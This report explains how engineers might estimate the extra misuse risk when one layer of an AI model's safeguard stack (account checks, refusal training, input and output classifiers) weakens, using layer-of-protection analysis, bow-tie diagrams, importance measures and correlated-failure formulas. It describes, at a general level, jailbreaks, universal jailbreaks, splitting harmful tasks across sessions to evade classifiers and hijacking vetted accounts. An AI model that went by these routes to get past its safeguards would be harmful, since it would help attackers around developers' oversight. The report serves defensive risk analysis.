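# How Weakening One Layer Changes Misuse Risk in Layered AI Safeguards

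## Layered safeguards and what it means for one to degrade

Some AI models can give real help with serious crimes, such as breaking into a computer network or growing a dangerous pathogen. Developers who sell access to these models use several safeguards, because every safeguard lets some harmful requests through. They train the model to refuse such requests, run separate programs that check its inputs and outputs, and control who may have an account. Each safeguard is called a layer, and all the layers around one model make up its stack.

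Layers also change after the developer installs them. Attackers find new tricks, customers retrain the model, and banned users come back under new names. A layer degrades when it becomes more likely to let a harmful request through or takes less effort to get past. How much extra harm follows depends on the other layers and on what the attacker could have done without the model.

This report concerns misuse, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The definition excludes damage a model does with no malicious user involved.

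### One request on its way through

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the layered safeguards of a hypothetical developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a real set, built around a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without a person guiding each step. The two are similar enough to follow a single request through both. Suppose a person with no special training wants working attack code for the control system of a water plant.

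Someone seeking to misuse the model first needs an account. The hypothetical developer uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which tie each account to a real identity, for instance through a government login service. These checks can turn away people who cannot or will not identify themselves, and they make it hard to get a second account after a ban. But they verify only identity, so someone with a clean record passes regardless of what he plans to ask. OpenAI also uses identity to grant extra access: vetted security researchers may get help that the safeguards block for everyone else.

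His request then goes to an input classifier, a program trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. In the stack Clymer and colleagues describe, the classifier runs on every request, immediately rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. Its only input is the request, so if he disguises the question as a homework exercise, the text may contain nothing for the classifier to catch.

Requests that get through reach the model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful ones. The model works from the whole conversation, so an earlier remark about the water plant can reveal the harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking question. But the attacker also talks directly to the model and can try to manipulate it. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safeguarded model give help it is meant to refuse, and a universal jailbreak does so for nearly any request. For accounts that look risky,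 OpenAI switches Astra to a stricter refusal boundary, so it also refuses many requests with both innocent and harmful uses.

If the model answers, an output classifier reviews the request and the answer together. A harmful request disguised as homework tends to get caught here, because attack code is recognizable however the question was framed. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, then a slower "safety reasoner" to decide what kind of threat the answer poses, if any, and block high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activations as it writes. If the pattern looks bad, the system pauses the output to the user until a separate check clears it. The input check, refusal and output check therefore don't run strictly in that order, since some checking happens while the model is still writing.

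Most of the remaining safeguards act too late to stop this request, but they help stop later ones. In the hypothetical stack, a user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. It adds these jailbreaks to the training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

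### Where the safeguards enter the risk

Risk analysts write misuse risk as a product:

misuse risk = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The result is an expected loss per year, in money or in lives. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) works through a case of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this example, ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, so the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

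*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides the product into more factors, with a separate probability for each step that an attack requires. It also estimates the risk twice, once for attackers who make little or no use of AI and once with the AI's contribution. A system's uplift is the increase in risk over a world without it. Safeguards on a model can remove at most this uplift, so they don't reduce the risk from attacks that ransomware groups could already carry out without the system.

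The layers act on different factors. Account checks and bans mainly reduce the number of attempts, since some people give up. Refusals and classifiers reduce the probability of success by withholding help. Safeguards can also reduce damage, if a person who gets half the help he wanted settles for a smaller attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies four quantities for each pathway to harm: the baseline volume of opportunities, the additional volume that AI enables, the probability of success and the damage. It then weights the result by an "exposure" factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Safeguards could be included in this factor, with a good stack lowering exposure. But one number would then represent the entire stack, and an analyst who wants to know the effect of one weaker classifier would have to separate out each layer's contribution.

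It helps to write out how withheld help affects success. Let *a* be the probability that the attacker gets the help he needs, *s₁* his chance of success with it and *s₀* his chance without it. Then

p = a·s₁ + (1 − a)·s₀

If a degraded layer raises *a* by some amount, *p* rises by that amount times (*s₁* − *s₀*). Where the model adds little to what a search engine offers, *s₁* and *s₀* are nearly equal, and even losing the whole stack changes *p* little. Where a novice has almost no chance of succeeding without the model, *s₀* is close to zero, and preventing misuse depends mostly on the stack.

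Published tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that an attack gets answered. This rate does not measure *p*, and it is a poor substitute even for *a*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which is defined only once someone has specified the kinds of harmful request, the criteria for success and the conditions the attacker works under. The rate also depends on how testers combine repeated tries, since counting the best of fifty answers is a different measurement from counting the only answer. Changing any of these choices changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

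The way answers are checked can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an "attack" that consisted of asking the same unchanged question many times. Its measured success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review.

An attacker who gets a harmful answer still has to act on it. For biological weapons, OpenAI hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer. That is a reasonable guess about novices. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming, in which testers attack a system on the developer's behalf, can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk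 needs more research. A higher attack success rate on a fixed test, with the same judge and the same number of tries, is decent evidence that a layer has weakened, but it does not measure the extra harm.

### The Swiss cheese picture

A stack of safeguards is based on the principle of defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes this as assembling layers so that none of them "is exclusively relied upon", and lists similar approaches in aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and nuclear weapons design. The best-known picture of the idea is aviation's Swiss cheese model, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) traces to work by James Reason. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

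AI risk management has adopted the Swiss cheese model, along with a comparison to infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail some of the time, yet together they can cut infections substantially. The slices, or safeguards, need not all belong to the AI developer. Someone who has talked an AI model into helping with a pathogen still has to buy reagents, and controls on reagent sales are another slice. The Swiss cheese model explains why an imperfect safeguard can be worth having and why one safeguard is seldom enough.

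The drawing is much less useful for working out what happens when one of the holes grows. It doesn't show how big the holes are, so a layer that stops half of all attacks looks the same as one that stops 999 in 1,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", which is about right. The drawing also doesn't distinguish holes that line up by chance from holes that line up because several slices share a flaw that lets one trick defeat them all.

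Unlike ice on a wing, an attacker deliberately looks for gaps that line up across the layers. He notices which requests are blocked, rewords them, tries again, and may publish whatever worked. Some of OpenAI's own tests use attackers of this sort, which read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, the defence counts as successful only when all *n* fail.

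An invented stack can supply the missing sizes. The miss probability of a layer is the probability that it fails to stop a harmful request, for a stated kind of attacker and attack. Take a novice who uses jailbreaks that are already public, and give the invented stack these values:

| Layer (invented example) | Miss probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 0.5 | Half of the novices who should not have an account get one that works |
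| Refusal training | 0.2 | The model answers one harmful request in five |
| Classifiers, input and output taken as one layer | 0.05 | One harmful exchange in twenty goes through |

None of these numbers comes from a measurement, and they would be higher for a more skilled attacker. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, but this is correct only under conditions that real stacks may not meet.

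### Four things that people call failure

When an AI system gives harmful help, people say that its safeguards failed. "Failed" can describe four situations, which require different changes to the numbers used to estimate misuse risk.

A jailbreak can succeed without the layer having degraded, because the layer was never perfect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the refusal layer before the model went on sale. That leak rate belongs in the layer's starting value, like the 0.2 in the invented stack, and a jailbreak found in launch week may just be part of it.

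A layer can also weaken without anyone changing it. On OpenAI's ordinary test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for safe responses. On severe biology prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak earlier models, it refused 10.3%. OpenAI deliberately made the second set difficult for these models and warns that it does not represent real traffic, so the two figures do not track a decline over time. They do show how much a miss probability can rise once a well-fitted attack exists and spreads. Clymer and colleagues also expect miss probabilities to change after release, because the pool of adversaries grows. Further training can weaken the model's refusals as well. Weakening of this kind would raise the 0.2 in the invented stack.

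In other cases the developer removes a layer on purpose. Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous uses in real time, but gives some users access to models whose output those classifiers do not restrict. OpenAI loosens its safeguards for vetted defenders under a programme named Daybreak Blue, which raises Astra's completion rate for writing proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%. Monitoring and the blocks on the highest-risk help stay on. A layer that is removed entirely has a miss probability of 1, so the risk for those users depends on the vetting and the remaining layers. Someone who takes over a vetted account also gets the looser safeguards, and OpenAI counts compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

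Finally, an attacker can go around the layer by breaking an attack into steps that are each permissible and spreading them over several sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI includes this route in its threat model. The attack can succeed even if every classifier works as well as it did at launch, because no single message is one that a classifier should block. Retraining the classifiers on more examples of plainly harmful requests would not help. The three invented numbers also stay the same, but the analyst has to add to the model a second path to the same harm, with its own miss probabilities. OpenAI's remedy is to give its monitors more context for high-risk users, so that they can detect abuse spread across conversations.

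To an outsider, all four can look the same because each can end with a harmful answer on a forum. To tell whether a layer has weakened or always leaked, the developer needs an earlier result from the same test, scored by the same judge. Finding a detour requires a record of what the same person asked elsewhere.

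## Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities

Once a developer knows that a layer has weakened, it still has to work out how much more harmful help gets through the whole stack. Chemical engineers have a standard method for this sort of calculation, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Chemical plants also rely on imperfect safeguards, such as alarms, automatic shut-offs and relief valves, and their managers have to decide whether they have enough of them. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from an industry body called the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), people sometimes settled such questions by emotional appeals or by deferring to the loudest person in the room. LOPA lets them base the discussion on a calculation instead, by multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities.

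### How the method works

The calculation starts from an initiating event, which is whatever would lead to the accident if no safeguard worked:

frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a layer fails when it is needed. Suppose a tank begins to overfill once every ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in 10, and the control loop that should close the valve fails one time in 100. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists both failure probabilities as typical. The tank then spills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. That figure is only a rough estimate, since LOPA works in orders of magnitude.

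For misuse of an AI model, the initiating event is an attempt, and each layer's PFD is the probability that it misses the attempt. The invented stack lets through 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005 of attempts, so a novice gets the help he wanted in five of every 1,000. This is an estimate of *a*, the probability that the attacker gets help.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers are in series, meaning that harm requires all of them to fail. Teaching slides from Purdue University describe LOPA as a "simplified event tree". An event tree branches at every layer into success and failure, and LOPA follows the single path on which every layer fails. The layers don't have to act in a fixed order. For example, an output classifier that runs while the model is still writing is in series with the model's refusals, as long as a harmful answer has to get past both.

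The layers must also be independent, meaning that one layer's failure does not make another's more likely. A jailbreak that gets past both the model and its classifiers violates this condition, so the true probability that all the layers fail is higher than the product. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

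Finally, each layer has to be able to stop the event by itself. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005, requires a layer to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A sensor that only sounds an alarm when the tank is too full is an incomplete layer, because someone or something still has to stop the flow. Many AI safeguards are incomplete in the same way. A classifier that flags a conversation for a human to read the next morning may lead to a ban, but it doesn't stop tonight's request, so it should get no factor in the product, unlike the invented classifiers, which block requests.

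AI developers could copy other practices from the British guidance. In its simplest version, two safeguards that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one layer. By that rule, developers would be prudent to treat the input and output classifiers as a single layer if they share a base model or training data. The guidance also recommends failure data from the actual site over manufacturers' data, because manufacturers may test their components in ideal conditions. The same concern applies to a developer's own jailbreak tests.

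It also caps how much some layers can reduce the calculated risk. For an alarm that runs through the plant's ordinary control system, the cap is a factor of ten. The invented classifiers miss one exchange in twenty, so they reduce the risk by a factor of twenty. If an analyst applied the same cap to them, their failure probability would be entered as 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the stack's would rise from 0.005 to 0.01. The cap seems a reasonable default for a layer with a short record against real attackers.

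### Recording what can weaken a layer

LOPA uses a failure probability for each layer but leaves out what might change it. Engineers record that in a bow-tie diagram. The centre of the diagram is the "top event", the moment when people lose control of the hazard. Threats are on the left and consequences on the right, and the barriers sit on the lines that connect them to the centre. In the invented stack, the threat is a novice who asks for attack code, the top event is the model giving him working code, and the three layers are the barriers between the two. The barriers on the right are protections that still work after he has the code, such as the water plant's own network security.

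CCPS's *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), written with the Energy Institute, adds side branches to this picture. Each side branch leads from a degradation factor to the barrier it weakens. CCPS defines a degradation factor as a situation, condition, defect or error that defeats a barrier or makes it less effective. A newly published jailbreak is a degradation factor for refusal training, and a supply of cheap replacement accounts is one for access controls. The side branch also includes degradation controls, which keep the factor from impairing the barrier. Examples are paying people to report jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers daily on what they report.

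*Bow Tie Methodology*, from Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, uses the term "defeating factor" and says that such a factor cannot cause the top event itself. A jailbreak posted on a forum does nothing until someone combines it with a harmful request. The analyst should therefore raise a miss probability and leave the number of attempts unchanged, unless the publicity also tempts more people to try. Daily retraining never blocks a request, so it has no miss probability of its own to multiply. The classifiers' miss probability of 0.05 already includes the benefit of retraining, so multiplying by another number for it would count that benefit twice.

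*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) more loosely allows an inadequate safeguard to count as a source of risk. That works well for a checklist, but anyone calculating the risk has to specify which number the inadequate safeguard changes.

Degradation controls can fail too. DASA advises against showing what could defeat these controls in the diagram, while CCPS allows extra levels for it. For AI safeguards, the extra level seems worth including, even though it clutters the diagram. For example, paying people to report jailbreaks only helps if the person who finds one would rather have the money than keep using it.

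For every layer, the British guidance has auditors ask how its performance could degrade, what they need to check and how often, and how they can confirm that the checks are rigorous enough. These questions apply to a classifier as written.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend bow ties to companies that aim to build AI as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. They like the method's simplicity and focus on controls. They think event trees and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) may be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve political, economic and social interactions as well as failing components. This objection also applies to LOPA, which is one path through an event tree. It is persuasive for estimates of the total risk from advanced AI, but less so for the much narrower question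 of how one weaker classifier changes the misuse risk from one kind of request.

### What one weaker layer does to the total

Suppose attackers find a jailbreak that the invented classifiers often miss, and their miss probability goes from 0.05 to 0.5:

before: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005

after: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

Ten times as many attempts get through, 50 in 1,000 instead of 5. The other two layers' failure probabilities appear in both lines and cancel out of the ratio. A developer with only a vague idea of how well its access controls work can therefore still calculate the proportional rise, provided the layers are independent and the attacker has no other way in.

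On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra let through 8.5% of requests and its predecessor 41%. If a developer replaced Astra's refusals with the older model's and left the other layers unchanged, then by the formula 4.8 times as many requests would get through the whole stack. This estimate is rough because the tests average over a fixed set of jailbreaks, while a real attacker would pick the one that works best.

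Losing a layer entirely raises its miss probability to 1, the maximum. If the layer had missed a fraction *p* of attempts, its loss multiplies the total by 1/*p*, which undoes exactly the reduction it provided. In the invented stack, losing the access controls doubles the total, losing the refusals multiplies it by 5, and losing the classifiers multiplies it by 20. Losing the strongest layer therefore increases the total the most. *Layers of Protection Analysis*, from the consultancy Primatech, calls 1/*p* the "risk reduction factor".

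Two stacks that let through the same share of attempts can differ greatly in how much worse they get when one layer fails. Three layers that each miss about 17% of attempts let through about 0.5% in total, the same as the invented stack. Losing any one of them multiplies that total by just under 6, while losing a single layer of the invented stack can multiply it by 20. A developer that expects to lose a layer occasionally, without knowing which, should prefer the stack with equally strong layers if it costs about the same.

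When two layers weaken together, their effects multiply. If the refusals' failure probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the classifiers' from 0.05 to 0.5, the total becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, an increase of 0.095. Separately, the two changes would add 0.005 and 0.045, which together are about half as much. Reviewers who assess each change only against the original stack will miss the additional risk.

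CCPS describes a chart, used at some plants, of the barriers that must be working before a given activity can start. Staff have to repair an impaired barrier or replace it with an equivalent. The product formula shows how good the equivalent has to be. In the invented example, with the classifiers' miss probability at 0.5, the developer could bring the product back to 0.005 by cutting the miss probability of the refusals from 0.2 to 0.02 or of the access controls from 0.5 to 0.05. Either would be hard to do quickly, so the developer might do better to switch off the dangerous capability until it has repaired the classifiers.

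### Ranking the layers

Reliability engineers have standard measures of how much each component matters. Two of them are suited to analyzing degradation, and Haugen and Rausand give the formulas for both in *Importance of Basic Events*.

Write *Q* for the probability that an attempt gets through the whole stack and *qᵢ* for the miss probability of layer *i*. Let *Q(1ᵢ)* be the value of *Q* if layer *i* is certain to fail, and *Q(0ᵢ)* its value if layer *i* is certain to work. Then

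Q = qᵢ · Q(1ᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) · Q(0ᵢ)

Birnbaum importance, which the Hungarian-American professor Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the rate at which *Q* rises as *qᵢ* rises:

Birnbaum importance = ∂Q/∂qᵢ = Q(1ᵢ) − Q(0ᵢ)

In a pure series stack, a perfect layer stops everything, so *Q(0ᵢ)* is zero. A layer's Birnbaum importance is then the product of the other layers' miss probabilities. For the invented classifiers, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

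Risk achievement worth is a ratio. It compares the total if the layer is certain to fail with the total today:

risk achievement worth = Q(1ᵢ) / Q

For the classifiers this is 0.1 / 0.005 = 20, the same 1/*p* as before.

| Layer (invented example) | Miss probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Refusal training | 0.2 | 0.025 | 5 |
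| Classifiers | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |

Both measures rank the classifiers first, but they quantify different things. Birnbaum importance shows how much the total rises when a layer is partly weakened. If a layer's miss probability rises by 0.1, the total rises by 0.01 for the classifiers, 0.0025 for the refusals and 0.001 for the access controls. Because *Q* is linear in each *qᵢ*, this works for large changes as well as small ones. In the earlier example, the classifiers' miss probability rose by 0.45, and multiplying that by their Birnbaum importance of 0.1 gives the 0.045 rise in the total.

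Haugen and Rausand point out that a layer's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own miss probability, which they say may be seen as a weakness. If the invented classifiers missed half of everything, their Birnbaum importance would still be 0.1, while their risk achievement worth would fall from 20 to 2. This independence is hardly a defect for studying degradation, because the risk added by a further slip depends on what the other layers would catch. Birnbaum importance also shows that weakening one layer makes the others more important. When the classifiers' miss probability rises to 0.5, the Birnbaum importance of the refusals rises from 0.025 to 0.25, so the same slip in refusal training adds ten times as much risk as before.

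Risk achievement worth is more common in practice. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to show which safety features most need reliability assurance and maintenance. The NRC's later guidance, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, lists it as one of two commonly used measures and describes Birnbaum's as only occasionally used. Its drawback is that it assumes total failure. A new jailbreak seldom makes a classifier miss everything, so a score of 20 is the worst case for that layer, and the likely damage is smaller.

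Fussell-Vesely importance, the other commonly used measure, can't rank the layers here. It is roughly the share of system failures to which a component's failure contributed. When harm requires every layer to fail, each layer's failure contributes to every case of harm, so all three layers score 1.

Haugen and Rausand also suggest using Birnbaum importance to decide where better data is worth the effort. An analyst can start with rough guesses, compute the measure, and then spend most of the time on the components that score highest. In the invented stack, an error of 0.01 in the classifiers' miss probability changes the result ten times as much as the same error for the access controls.

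### A route that avoids the stack

So far every attempt has had to pass all three layers. An attacker may have other options, such as splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces or running an openly downloadable model that has no stack around it. The full formula in the British fuel-storage guidance allows for such alternatives. It calculates a separate product for each initiating event, using only the layers that protect against that event, and adds the results.

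This example gives the novice a second route to the same harmful help, with an invented probability of 0.01 that no layer affects. The total is 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 before the classifiers weaken and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 afterwards. The weakening therefore multiplies the total by four, although it multiplies the stack's figure by ten.

The increase is still 0.045, because adding a constant to both figures lowers their ratio without changing their difference. For the same reason, the classifiers' Birnbaum importance stays at 0.1 while their risk achievement worth drops from 20 to 7.3. The difference is therefore the better guide to how many more people will get dangerous help, since a tenfold increase in risk can be large or trivial depending on what else is in the total.

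The second route also limits what the stack can achieve, since even a flawless stack would only lower the total from 0.015 to 0.01. An analyst who overlooks this route will overstate the proportional damage from a weak classifier and understate the total risk, and cannot detect the error from the arithmetic alone.

Adding the two routes' probabilities is an approximation that works when both are small. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try both, the exact total is 1 − (1 − *Q*)(1 − *b*), where *b* is the probability for the second route. With *b* at 0.01, the total after the weakening is 0.0595, close to the 0.06 that addition gives. But if the second route works 80% of the time, the total goes from 0.801 to 0.81. The weakening then adds only 0.009, instead of the 0.045 that addition gives, because most of the people who benefit from the weak classifier would have got the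 help anyway.

### More than one try

The invented figures describe a single attempt, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *Q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − Q)ⁿ

| Number of tries (invented example) | Classifiers at 0.05 | Classifiers at 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.226 | 9.1 |
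| 200 | 0.63 | nearly 1 | 1.6 |

Over five tries, the weakening still makes success about nine times as likely. Over 200 tries, it multiplies a patient attacker's chance of success by only 1.6, since he was already more likely than not to get through the original stack. It mainly reduces his work, from an average of 200 tries to 20. How much a weak classifier matters therefore depends a lot on how persistent attackers are and how many tries the developer allows them.

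Real tries are not independent. One reason is that the invented stack's 0.5 for access controls is a share of people (half of the novices get a working account), while the other two numbers are shares of requests. The formula above is correct only if the novice applies for a new account before every request. If he applies only once, his chance of success over 200 tries is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), or 0.43, and the weakening raises it to 0.5. It can't go higher, because the other half of the novices never get an account.

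Differences between attackers have a similar effect. Suppose one novice in 100 knows a trick that beats the whole stack half the time, and the other 99 have no chance. The average success rate per try is again 0.005. But if each novice tries 200 times, only about 1% succeed, compared with the 63% that the formula gives, because the other 99 fail every time. Applying the formula to an average success rate from a test ignores these differences and can greatly overstate how many attackers succeed.

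Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who rewords refused requests may have a much better chance on his fiftieth try than on his first. Once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it, and later successes take almost no effort. Bans cut the series of tries short, sometimes after a handful of suspicious requests, unless he can open another account. Because these effects are large and work in opposite directions, the formula is not reliable even as an upper or lower bound. A developer that wants to know what 50 tries can achieve has to let testers make 50 tries under the account rules a real attacker would face.

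## Layers that fail together

Multiplying the layers' miss probabilities gives the chance that an attack gets past all of them only if the layers fail independently, which designers of AI safeguards often assume. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) describes seven layers for government chatbots and multiplies their failure probabilities in this way. Its theoretical analysis finds that layering can make successful attacks ten to a hundred times rarer than with a single layer, even with some correlation between failures. But when Patil simulated four of the layers, they detected 72.9% of the adversarial scenarios. The other 27% got through, so the four layers cut successful attacks by less than a factor of four.

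Layers that tend to miss the same requests let through more than multiplication predicts. They also respond differently when one of them weakens.

### Two layers that miss the same requests

Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the miss probabilities of two layers that check the same request. The probability that both miss it is

joint miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if they fail independently and positive if they tend to miss the same requests. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of the two layers is the joint miss rate minus *p₁p₂*, and each layer's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

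In the invented stack, refusal training misses 0.2 of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 0.05. Multiplying these gives a joint miss rate of 0.01. If ρ is 0.3, also an invented number, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.087, or 0.026, and the joint miss rate becomes 0.036. If the access controls fail independently of the other two layers, the whole stack then lets through 18 attempts in 1,000 instead of 5.

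When a new jailbreak raises the classifiers' miss probability to 0.5 and ρ stays at 0.3, the joint miss probability rises to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is 4.4 times its starting value. If the layers were independent, it would rise tenfold.

| ρ (invented example) | Joint miss, classifiers at 0.05 | Joint miss, classifiers at 0.5 | Multiplier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.09 |
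| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.12 | 6.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.16 | 4.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.45 | 0.049 | 0.19 | 3.9 | 0.14 |

Correlation between the layers' failures raises the starting risk and reduces how much losing a layer multiplies it. With ρ at 0.3, the classifiers catch 95% of all harmful requests but only 82% of those the model answers. If the classifiers fail completely, everything the model answers gets through, so the risk is 0.2 whatever ρ is. Losing them therefore multiplies the risk by 5.5, compared with 20 if failures were uncorrelated.

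As ρ rises in the table, the multiplier shrinks, but the increase in the joint miss grows from 0.09 to 0.14. A developer who wrongly assumes the layers are independent would therefore overestimate this jailbreak's multiplier and underestimate how many more people get dangerous help.

The correlation can't take any value between −1 and 1. Two layers can't both miss more often than the better one misses alone, and this puts a ceiling on ρ. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives it as

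ρ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

where *p₁* is the smaller miss probability. For 0.05 and 0.2 the ceiling is 0.46, so a correlation of 0.3 is already about two thirds of the maximum. An analyst also can't simply borrow a correlation measured on other layers. A value of 0.6 would be impossible here, since it implies that the two layers jointly miss more requests than the classifiers miss on their own.

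### What happens to the correlation when a layer weakens

The example assumed that ρ stayed at 0.3 while the classifiers became ten times worse, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the classifiers still miss every request they used to miss, and the new jailbreak adds enough misses to raise their miss rate to 0.5. The joint miss rate then depends on which additional requests they miss.

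If the new misses all fall on requests that the model refuses anyway, the joint miss stays at 0.036. If they are spread evenly over the requests that the classifiers used to catch, the joint miss about triples, to 0.114, and ρ falls to 0.07. If they include every request that the model answers, the joint miss reaches 0.2 and ρ rises to 0.5. The same measured rise in the classifiers' miss probability, from 0.05 to 0.5, can thus multiply the risk by anything from 1 to 5.5. A jailbreak that also gets past the model's refusals would raise their miss probability too, and the risk could then rise further.

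A developer can avoid guessing at ρ by measuring how often the classifiers miss a harmful request that the model has answered. Multiplying that rate by the share of harmful requests that the model answers gives the joint miss. In the example, the rate was 0.18 before the weakening and 0.18, 0.57 or 1 afterwards, depending on the case. To measure it, testers would run the classifiers on exchanges in which a jailbreak has already worked on the model. A standard set of harmful requests, most of which the model would refuse, could give a very different figure.

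With three or more layers, the miss probability of each layer and the correlation between each pair no longer determine how often all the layers miss at once. Two stacks can match on all of these figures and still differ in how often they fail completely.

### One cause that defeats several layers

A correlation describes how often layers fail together but not why. Reliability engineers have a simple model of the cause, called the beta factor, which Yang describes as the conditional probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. Suppose that identical layers each miss with probability *p*, and that a share β of each layer's misses comes from a cause that defeats all of them. For two layers, approximately,

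joint miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

In an invented example, two classifiers each have a miss rate of 0.05, and β, the share of misses that come from a shared cause, is 0.1. The shared cause contributes 0.005 and the separate causes 0.002, so the joint miss rate is 0.007, almost three times the 0.0025 obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. Adding a third identical classifier only lowers the joint rate to 0.0051, and more copies cannot bring it below 0.005, because the shared cause makes all of them miss at once.

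The effect is larger with more layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Even a beta factor of 0.1 makes the figure about one in 100, which is a hundred million times the rate under independence.

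Weakening both layers through a shared cause is more dangerous than weakening one alone. If a trick fools one classifier on an additional 4% of requests, the share that both classifiers miss rises by much less than 4 percentage points, because the other classifier still catches most of those requests. If the trick fools both classifiers on the same requests, the full 4% gets through. The shared cause might be a universal jailbreak, or fine-tuning that damages a model the developer also uses as a classifier.

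The British fuel-storage rule counts safeguards that share a sensor as one layer, which amounts to setting β at 1. For AI safeguards, an analyst would have to choose some lower value without the long failure records that plant engineers have. The simple formula also assumes that the layers are identical, but refusals and classifiers differ.

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) models an attacker who breaks one layer and uses it to reach the next. Chemical plants have a control system, which runs the process, and a safety system, which shuts the process down if it becomes dangerous. Engineers give the two systems separate sensors, valves and power supplies so that their physical failures are close to independent. But the systems often exchange data over a link. An attacker who takes over the control system can use this link to attack the safety system, which may be easier than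 attacking it directly because the safety system trusts messages from the control system.

Let *b* be the probability that a direct attack on the control system succeeds and *s* the same for the safety system. Let *x* be the probability that an attacker in the control system can get from there into the safety system, and *y* the probability of getting across the other way. Rearranged, the formula for both systems falling to an attack is

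both fail = bs + b(1 − s)x + s(1 − b)y

Without the link, *x* and *y* are zero, so the probability that both systems fail is *bs*. Tantawy and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.033 and *y* at 0.28 for a test system at Qatar University in which industrial controllers run a simulated chemical reactor. With invented values of 0.01 for *s* and 0.28 for *x*, the probability that both systems fail is 0.012. Without the link it would be 0.00033, so the link makes a double failure 37 times as likely.

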